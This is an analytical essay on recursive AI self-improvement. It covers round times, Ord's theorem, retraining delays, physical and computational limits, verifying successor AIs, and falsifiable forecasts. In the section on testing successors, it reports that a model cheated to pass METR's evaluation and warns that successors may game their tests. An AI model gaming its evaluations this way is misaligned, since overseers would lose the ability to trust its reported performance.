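Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies seem able to gain only once from filtering poor text out of a training set, but AI could help design better training environments for a long time. Gundlach and colleagues found less room for gains from text data, since most of the historical web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. Neither Millidge's claim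 nor this comparison establishes how much data an AI would need to learn good research judgement, where even expert reviewers often disagree about the right answer.

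## Checking how long each round of improvement takes

Even a company with enough chips and data has to wait for each improvement to take effect. A better training method speeds up research only after the company has trained a model with it and started using that model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that forecasters have neglected generation time, even though it determines whether growth could reach infinity at a finite date.

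### Between exponential and infinite growth

Most models treat improvement as continuous. In the equation used earlier, dA/dt = kAʳ, A becomes infinite in finite time whenever r is above 1. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that an exponent closer to 1 only postpones the date. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time if r is 2 and after 100 units if r is 1.01.

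Some other equations avoid the infinity. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time to climb from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

For f(A) = A² and a start at 2, the integral is half a unit of time. For f(A) = A ln A, the integral is infinite. In this case ln A grows exponentially, so A equals A₀ raised to the power eᵗ, which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every time t. Starting at 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 2.7 × 10¹⁶ after four.

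AI research could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from each other's work. But very few equations in continuous models give this kind of growth. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time again, and Ord expects that duplicated work or harder problems could easily make growth slower.

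### The singularity theorem

Ord's main result concerns improvement that comes in rounds. Suppose the first round takes time T₁ and adds ΔA₁ to capability, the second takes T₂ and adds ΔA₂, and so on. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the round times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity.

If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite number, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that number, however many rounds there are. If the round times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds. Those rounds all finish before the total round time has elapsed, so capability passes every level before then.

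So a process with a fixed round time can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much it gains in each round. In a continuous model, dA/dt = A² reaches infinity in a finite time. Adding A² once a year instead, starting from A = 1, gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. This is another double exponential. Such growth was a rare exception in continuous models, but with fixed rounds it becomes normal for any process whose gains rise faster than in proportion to A.

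An endless series of improvement rounds can finish in a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, while rounds of 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64 years. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) found this threshold in a model where computers do the research that makes computers faster. Growth is exponential if the computers' total speed is proportional to accumulated knowledge, but it reaches infinity in a finite time if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec was surprised that such a mild assumption was enough.

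### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

An older model shows how much a minimum round time matters. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once AI had doubled that number, costs would halve every two years, the same money would buy more AI scientists, and the pace would keep rising.

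In Solomonoff's model, the time to reach infinity depends on spending. It is 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as much research capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that budget it is about 11 years, and with a hundredth it is 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down. He pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and then with integrated circuits. He still thought 100-fold growth in 11 years was very likely.

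Ord uses a simpler version. Computing speed doubles in two years, the AI researchers then work twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one lasts a month. By the end of year 4, when speed in the original version reaches infinity, speed in this version has doubled six times, and it then doubles monthly.

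| Shortest possible round | Total growth by the end of year 4 | Further growth in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – |
| 1 day | 2,048 times | 10¹¹⁰ times |
| 1 week | 256 times | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2 times |

Any minimum round length keeps growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the speed of growth still depends on that minimum. Growth would reach some physical limit within a year if each round took a day, but would be slower than the recent growth of effective compute if each round took a year.

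### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasts usually give a doubling time, which combines the length of a round with the gain it brings:

doubling time = T / log₂(gain)

A one-year round that doubles capability and a two-year round that quadruples it both have a doubling time of one year. The doubling time can also fall while rounds stay the same length. If every round takes a year and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. It halves every round, as in Solomonoff's example, but capability never becomes infinite.

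Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year. An observer who assumed the usual equation would conclude that the measure was heading to infinity, but under this pattern it never reaches infinity.

A doubling time can also be much shorter than the generation time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, although a chip factory takes years to build. This is possible because investors are paying for many factories and data centres at once, before the previous chips have proved worthwhile. A self-sustaining loop would have to wait for those chips to prove worthwhile before expanding. If a full round of building and using a factory took two years, each round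 would have to multiply capacity by more than six to match the present pace.

### Growth limited by delay

Burtsev gets a similar result from continuous equations that include a delay τ, the time before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. Where R is his reproduction number, the effect of an extra improvement can't grow at a continuous rate faster than

(ln R) / τ

An improvement must go through the whole loop before it can contribute to further improvement, and each pass multiplies its effect by at most R. Most of Burtsev's scenarios use a delay of six months. With that delay and R = 2, the effect can grow at most fourfold a year.

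Hiring more researchers or running them faster can bring growth closer to this limit but not past it. Suppose that without feedback the effect would fade at a continuous rate of 1 a year as problems got harder. With R = 2 and the same delay, growth would be 1.7-fold a year. It would be 3.2-fold if research went ten times as fast, and 3.9-fold if research went a hundred times as fast. Shortening the delay to 0.3 years, which Burtsev uses for competing closed laboratories, would raise the limit itself to tenfold a year.

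The formula describes how the effect of one added improvement spreads through later research. Outside money or people can make total capability grow faster for a time. The six-month delay is also an assumption, so it needs to be checked against how long real rounds take.

### How long rounds take at present

The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length.

| What changes | Approximate length of a round |
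|---|---|
| The scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools | Seconds |
| Post-training, which refines a model after its main training run | No reliable public figure |
| Pretraining, the main training run | About 3 months |
| A new generation of AI chips | About 2 years |
| A new chip factory | Years |
| A successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits | Decades |

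The first and last figures are Ord's rough estimates. The figure for chips is based on NVIDIA's, which took about four years to go from the H100 to Rubin, with one generation in between. That figure includes time for planning and sales as well as design, so a company in more of a hurry might take less time.

Pretraining has the best public record, and its rounds have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs of notable models have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. A separate analysis by Epoch AI puts the recent growth at 1.4 a year and estimates the longest run worth doing. A longer run uses the chips for more time, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the result of a run of length L that ends on a given date is proportional to

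L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. With algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient each year and hardware delivering 1.35 times the performance per dollar, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 per year, so the best length is 8.6 months. If run lengths stay on trend, they would reach 8.6 months around May 2027.

The same formula suggests that rounds would shorten if progress sped up. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, a run longer than about six weeks would be a waste, since a run started later would overtake it.

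So far, companies have mostly used better algorithms to train better models rather than to train equally good ones sooner. Claude has become much better at speeding up a small piece of training code, as described earlier, but a faster program shortens a round only if the company doesn't use the saving for a larger run. The technical minimum for a training run seems to be far below three months. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions about delays between chips, a run the size of Grok 4's could take as little as ten hours, and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP about six days. But even the smaller run would need about 2.6 million Rubin chips to finish in ten hours.

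A round also includes more than the training run: someone has to find the improvements, test the new model and put it to work. Shortening the training run alone doesn't shorten those steps. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) put the gap between new frontier models at one to two years. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

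### Whether retraining would stop an explosion

The same Forethought note, which is labelled as rough, estimates how much retraining would slow a software explosion. It assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation. The pace of AI progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so it still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly.

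In that calculation, training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over while runs still take 100 days and algorithms double in efficiency about once a month. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With 30-day runs at the start | With 100-day runs at the start |
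|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The forecast still goes to infinity because the model assumes that training never pauses and that each better algorithm helps as soon as someone finds it, so rounds have no minimum length. By Ord's theorem, a minimum length would remove the infinity but could leave the first year or so of the forecast almost unchanged.

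### Objections to the argument from round times

A critic could accept the theorem and still find it irrelevant, since a minimum of a few days per round allows nearly everything that people fear or hope for from an intelligence explosion. Ord largely agrees, noting that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year. The argument is therefore useful only with an estimate of the minimum, and the table of floors shows how much difference it makes whether that minimum is a week or three months.

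Another objection is that companies don't have to wait for the slow loops. They can rewrite scaffolds every hour and refine a model every few weeks while the next pretraining run is under way, and Forethought allows that such improvements might make an explosion very fast without retraining. Ord replies that the short loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would soon run out. If the first rewrite of a scaffold made a fixed model 25% better, the next added 12.5 percentage points, the next 6.25, and so on, infinitely many rewrites would make the model only 50% better. This loop could meet the theorem's condition on time, but it fails the condition on gains. Pretraining might offer unlimited gains, but its rounds can't become arbitrarily short. It is much less clear whether the gains from post-training would run out as quickly as those from scaffolds.

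A company could overlap three-month runs, starting one and releasing a new model each week, but each model would be based only on what the company knew three months earlier. The generation time would still be three months or more, and the company would have to divide its chips among about thirteen runs.

The most serious objection is that the theorem is about whether A becomes infinite, and every real process ends before that. Two examples from Ord illustrate this. In the first, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite only in the second, after about 100 months. But if both start at 1, then after little more than two months the first has passed 10⁶⁰⁰ and the second is at about 3, so anyone deciding what to prepare for would worry about the first.

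Ord accepts that his classification depends on what happens at the limit, and hopes it will still be a useful guide to finite cases. It is most useful for rejecting forecasts made by fitting a hyperbola to recent progress and reading off the date when the curve reaches infinity. Anyone who forecasts this way assumes that rounds can keep getting shorter, and has to explain which rounds can shorten and how.

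### Ord's phases and ceilings

Ord expects generation time to stop falling well before AI stops improving. If every round multiplies capability by about the same factor, an explosion would have the following phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
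4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum per doubling, reaching a ceiling of a millionfold improvement would take about 20 doublings. The first five would take almost four years. The other fifteen, three-quarters of the total, would happen after acceleration had stopped and would take 15 months.

The levelling off could follow the logistic equation

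dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. At a millionth of K the second term is negligible and growth looks purely exponential. At half of K the percentage growth rate has halved, and at 90% it is down to a tenth. Measurements from the early phases would therefore give almost no warning of where the ceiling was.

Growth might stop at the greatest intelligence that one star's energy can support, even if greater intelligence is possible. Going further would mean spreading to other stars, and since nothing travels faster than light, the reachable volume grows at most as the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion, doubling that volume would take another 260 years. Growth might also stop much sooner, at one of the lower limits described earlier. For example, a lack of training data in particular fields would leave an AI brilliant at some kinds of work and mediocre at others.

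Growth might also stall before any of these, because of some weakness in the AI that started the process or because each system was larger and more complicated than the last, and so harder to improve. Explosions that began with different systems could then end at quite different levels. A forecast of what AI will be able to do afterwards therefore needs reasons for both the speed of growth and the level at which it stops.

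## Checking what greater intelligence could and could not do

An AI vastly more intelligent than people might still be unable to do many things that physics allows. A physically possible task can take too many steps, require a prediction based on more precise measurements than any instrument can make, or depend on facts that nobody has collected. An AI that redesigns itself also needs a way to tell whether its successor is an improvement.

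### Tasks with a best possible performance

In noughts and crosses, a player who never loses can't get any better. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses this example to ask whether intelligence in general has an upper limit. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. That takes far too much computation, so players can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

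Hutter's measure of general intelligence has a similar limit. It scores agents from 0 to 1 on how well they achieve goals, averaged over all the environments they might face. Simpler environments count for more. The top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that would need infinite computing power. Intelligence on this scale can't become infinite, but it could still rise a long way. Hutter doubts that people are near the top, though he can't rule it out. He adds that a tiny difference in score might decide which of two competing agents wins.

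Thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog would never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thought. Hutter points out that if an agent speeds up but its surroundings don't, it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking. At a million times human speed, an AI would wait the equivalent of about 2,700 years for the result of a one-day experiment.

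### Problems with too many cases

A circuit with 309 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2³⁰⁹ combinations of inputs, or just over 10⁹³. Hans Bremermann estimated that a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits, so no computer on Earth could test every combination.

Engineers verify larger circuits than this by using their structure. A circuit that adds two 154-bit numbers and a carry has 309 inputs, but it can be built as a chain of 154 identical stages. Each stage adds two bits and the carry from the stage before, so it has only eight cases. If every stage is correct and passes its carry to the next, the whole sum must be correct. Checking all the stages takes 1,232 cases instead of 10⁹³.

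Not every circuit has such a convenient structure. Deciding whether any input makes an arbitrary circuit fail is one of a class of problems called NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem in this class in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof would apply only to the hardest cases, leaving open how hard it is to solve the cases people care about and how good an approximate answer could be.

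Better methods can help solve even problems that are hard in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is one such problem, yet in 2006 mathematicians used better methods as well as fast computers to find a route through 85,900 points and prove that no other was shorter. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, therefore goes too far in concluding that for some classes of problem, better solutions will come only from more hardware, not from higher intelligence.

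Computational hardness matters most when a problem has no structure that an algorithm can exploit. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more variables. A 256-bit encryption key has 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer built as a shell around the Sun and running at 300 K could erase 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, so even if testing a key erased only one bit, trying them all would take about 2 × 10²² years. A superintelligence would do better to steal the key or look for a flaw in the cipher, since nobody has proved that it has none.

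### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error e₀ in the first measurement doubles every d days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

If errors double every d days, measuring m times more precisely extends a forecast by d × log₂ m days. With a doubling time of two days, a thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement by about 40. Greater intelligence can help design the instruments and make full use of their data, but it can't recover information the instruments never recorded.

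The atmosphere may be even less predictable than this, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. Suppose the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. Even perfect instruments would then add only four days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather forecasts have a limit of this kind, at two to three weeks.

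But controlling a system can be much easier than predicting it. Nobody can predict which way a pole balanced on a hand will be leaning in a minute, but many people can keep it upright by correcting each small movement. An error that doubles every two days grows by 41% in one day, so a controller that removes 30% of the error each day can keep it from growing. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments could hold a chaotic system in a regular cycle.

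Controlling a system requires measuring it often enough and being able to push it hard enough, which is much easier with a laboratory device than with a hurricane. An AI might also choose a plan that doesn't need the prediction, such as building a sea wall high enough to protect a city whichever week the storm arrives.

### Facts that only an experiment can supply

Some questions can't be settled by thinking, because several answers fit everything known so far. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much a more intelligent researcher gains in this situation. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, treats intelligence as skill in choosing which hypothesis to test next. With probability β the researcher picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction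 r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

π = β + (1 − β)r

Intelligence raises β but doesn't shorten the test. The table applies the formula to a project that needs 50 productive tests in sequence and in which one hypothesis in ten is productive.

| β | Tests needed | Time at two weeks a test | Time at one hour a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 263 | 10 years | 11 days |
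| 0.9 | 55 | 2.1 years | 2.3 days |
| 1 (always right) | 50 | 1.9 years | 2.1 days |

Luuk's simulations show the same pattern. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, and 9.4 when the tests were 100 times as fast.

Luuk also derives a maximum speed-up from intelligence, equal to the ratio of the two values of β, which is 9 for the first two rows of the table. This result is less useful because nobody has measured β for human scientists. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the maximum would be 900.

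The minimum time in the last row is harder to avoid, but it assumes each test covers one hypothesis and tests run one at a time. If each yes-or-no test rules out half the remaining possibilities, 20 tests can find the right one among a million, and a laboratory with enough equipment can run many tests at once. The minimum time then depends on how many rounds of tests have to run one after another, as with the experiments needed for molecular machines.

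A superintelligence might also work out the answer from existing data. Luuk replies that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. The example can also support the opposite view, since the theorists were right 48 years before the detection. An AI confident enough in its theory might act without waiting for confirmation, and would sometimes be wrong.

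### Returns to intelligence in mathematics and the laboratory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more general argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares adding intelligence to adding pilots to an air force, which helps little if there are no planes left.

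Amodei listed five factors that can become the missing planes:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- the need for data
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones
- constraints from people, such as laws and required trials
- physical laws

He expected these factors to limit AI heavily at first, but thought AI would work around many of them over time. For biology, he forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up.

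Most of the list does not apply to mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, and if it is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step. AI has progressed very quickly here. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. By January 2026 AI tools had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems with little human help, and a proof-checking program had confirmed the result.

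AI has helped in laboratories too, but experiments there are still done in rounds. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. It tried more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The robots could run thousands of reactions at once, but GPT-5 could not use the results of a round until the reactions had finished.

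Medical trials take longer still. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. In its trial, published in June 2025, 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. A more intelligent AI might have found a better molecule sooner, but doctors would still have needed to watch patients long enough to see an effect. These examples are selected successes, so we can't use them to measure how much faster either field now moves. They support Amodei's distinction between work limited mainly by ideas and work also limited by the pace of cells, patients or regulators.

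Luuk's simulations suggest that the most intelligent agents lose the largest share of their advantage to required approvals, because they spend little time on anything else. In the case with fast digital tests, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Amdahl's law would predict the same pattern.

### Proving that a successor is sound

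An AI that rewrites itself could first try to prove that its successor will reason correctly. Suppose the AI accepts only what it can prove in a formal system T, and its successor will also reason in T. To approve the successor, the AI has to prove in T that everything provable in T is true.

Löb's theorem prevents an AI that reasons in a consistent formal system T from proving in T that all of T's proofs are sound. According to the theorem, if T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T can also prove P. This holds even if P is a false statement, such as 0 = 1. So if T could prove that all its proofs were sound, it could prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. The AI might approve a successor that used a weaker system, since T can often prove a weaker system sound. But after many generations, the successors would be able to prove much less than the original AI could.

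Yampolskiy describes another obstacle, Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Designers can partly avoid this by writing only programs that they know how to analyse. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. An AI could use the same approach for parts of its successor. To verify the whole successor, though, it would need an exact specification of what it means to be good at research, which nobody has written.

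Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little information. If nothing enters from outside, the nth version can be reconstructed from the original program and the number n, so it contains at most about log₂ n more bits than the original. After a million generations, that is about 20 bits. But this measure does not account for running time, and one program can be far faster or more capable than another of the same length. Real AI systems also take in new data, which the proof assumes does not happen.

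None of these theorems stops an AI from improving itself if it relies on tests instead of proofs. People can't prove their own reasoning sound either, and AI companies release new models without such proofs. If a successor passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 3/n. At that confidence, it takes about three thousand tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about three billion to show that it is below one in a billion.

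The tests don't show how a successor would perform on tasks unlike those in the sample, and it may learn to pass them by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Yampolskiy adds that nobody knows how to test general intelligence well above the tester's own level. Games are an exception, because two programs can play each other and the result shows which is stronger. Research has no such contest when it takes years to find out which of two ideas is better.

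Small errors can also accumulate, because a flaw that does no harm in one generation may survive and combine with later ones. If each new version had a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such flaw after 50 versions would be 39%. An AI could lower this risk by testing each version for longer, but every round of improvement would then take more time.

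### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, has argued since 2012 that self-improving AI would not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), he observes that the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress in most fields, by his judgement, has been roughly linear. He explains this with a simulation of a field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time and make the most valuable discoveries they can with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

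Chollet then models an AI whose discoveries each make it faster, but each is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 70%, all the discoveries together are worth only about 3.3 times the first. The AI's speed therefore approaches a ceiling, and progress slows towards zero. The ceiling follows from his assumption that the stock of discoveries about intelligence is limited. He acknowledges that growth could look exponential at first if the stock is large, and that he had not tested the model against data.

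In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued more broadly that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, culture and set of problems. He said that a human brain raised outside society doesn't develop human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional power over the world. He argued that civilisation as a whole creates new technology and already improves itself without an intelligence explosion. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

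Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems have no pattern. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, an observer who had seen a thousand heads in a row could still only guess at the next toss. The real world has patterns, and some methods find many more of them than others.

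He also argued that the limits of clever people don't establish the limits of AI. Human brains are all similar in size and design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what a very different mind could do. No human could have worked out Go strategy alone and then beaten the game's masters, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. This is a good reply to the claim that individuals can't outdo a civilisation's accumulated skill. It is weaker evidence about science, because AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer.

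Yudkowsky estimated that AI researchers thinking 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast, even without new physical experiments. The number is a guess, but it illustrates how a bottleneck could remove most of a speed-up and still leave a very large one. He was less persuasive when he cited the growth of world output against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially. Much of that economic growth came with a growing population, so it doesn't show that a system can accelerate when its inputs are fixed.

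Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has progressed linearly, but blamed human institutions. Unlike Chollet, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) argued in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* that science has been accelerating because it keeps producing better tools for science, and he expected this to continue. But he agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why certain people changed history.

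Chollet's later position allows for machines more intelligent than any person. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work eventually hardly matters. One of Yudkowsky's own examples, a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, illustrates such a limit. A simple rule that estimates the frequency from past tosses soon predicts almost as well as an observer who knew the figure from the start, which is the best any intelligence can do. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero found a great deal that centuries of human play had missed. Whether as much remains to be found in drug design, engineering or AI research depends on the field and can't be determined from general arguments about intelligence.

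## Turning the forecast into tests it could fail

Two writers looking at much the same AI systems disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts "exactly zero instances" of one in the sixty years since Good described it. Noahpinion treats the explosion as already under way and remarks on how little the world has changed. More data would not settle this, because they mean different things by the term. An observer can check a forecast only if the forecaster has said in advance what would count against it.

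### The procedure

1. Write the forecast as a chain of causes, in which each link has to hold before the next one matters.
2. Give each link a quantity, a way of measuring it and a date.
3. Name the result that would refute the link.
4. Write down what a rival account predicts for the same quantity.

People often leave out the last step, but it determines how much we can learn from a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 METR study in which experts and superforecasters (forecasters with exceptional records) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. If it triples, the experts will have given that outcome 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 92% and the experts 80%, a ratio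 of only 1.15, so we would learn very little about which group understood AI better.

A forecast can also cover too wide a range to fail. Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. According to the blogger snewman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson's median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5. The interval may honestly reflect his uncertainty, but it includes both ten months and twelve years. To test the forecast, people would also have to agree on when AI had passed 20%.

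The test should specify how much computing capacity has to exist for the result to count. Otherwise, a forecaster could blame any shortfall on politics afterwards, and the forecast could never fail. Local opposition, for example, led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A forecast of self-improvement

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), forecasts that hundreds of millions of AI systems could automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, that much progress would normally take ten and a half years, so the forecast implies about a tenfold speed-up. To gain five orders of magnitude in one year, efficiency would have to double every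 22 days on average.

The year begins when AI can do the research, so without a date for that, the forecast could stay open indefinitely. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A miss wouldn't refute Clark, because he left a 40% chance of one, but the end of 2028 can serve as a deadline for the first link.

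| Link | Quantity and date | Refuted by | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Share of randomly chosen research tasks that AI does as well as staff, at no greater cost, by the end of 2028 | Less than 90% | AI does the engineering, but people still choose the questions |
| Research speeds up | Pace of whole projects with AI compared with human staff alone, six months after the first link | Less than 10 times | A shortage of chips for experiments limits the gain to a few times |
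| Algorithms improve faster | Fall in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed score, a year after the first link | Less than 100-fold | 3- to 10-fold, as in published estimates of recent progress |
| The gains spread | Rate of improvement on work that has no automatic score and little training data, over the same year | No faster than before | Rapid gains only where a computer can check the answer |

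These thresholds are illustrative, and a forecaster could choose others before seeing the results. A 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would refute Aschenbrenner's timetable but would still be an extraordinary acceleration. The forecaster also has to fix the size of the training run in advance, because algorithms seem to have improved faster in large training runs than in small ones.

The fourth link matters because one rival account is compatible with the first three. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues, as described earlier, that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Even a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency wouldn't be evidence against this account, but rapid improvement in fields without such data would be.

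*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives that also gives a rough baseline for economic effects. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A gain many times larger would be evidence of broad progress, but a small gain would not rule out capable AI, because firms can be slow to use it.

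### A forecast of computing in orbit

SpaceX's Starmind is easier to test, because its licence already contains numbers and deadlines. The first claim to test is that a satellite can run its computers at the planned average of 175 kilowatts. The first launch is due in late 2027, so the result could come in 2028. If the satellite had to pause regularly to cool down, as Google's much smaller prototype does, that would refute the design but not orbital computing in general.

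The second link is the launch price per kilogram. In Google's comparison, the $200 per kilogram hoped for by about 2035 means launch costs of about $810 per kilowatt-year, while American data centres pay up to $3,000 for the same amount of electricity. Launch costs rise in proportion to the price per kilogram, so above about $740 per kilogram, launch alone would cost more than the most these data centres pay for electricity. A price above that level in 2035 would refute the economic case, at least for satellites as heavy as Google assumed. The rival account is that prices stay near today's $1,500 or more per kilogram.

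The third link is the number of flights. The table assumes 39 satellites per Starship, as in the earlier estimate, with launches spread evenly from 2028 and no replacement satellites.

| Licence deadline | Satellites added since the last deadline | Starship flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 100,000 | 320 |
| 2038 | 400,000 | 3,400 |
| 2040 | 500,000 | 6,400 |

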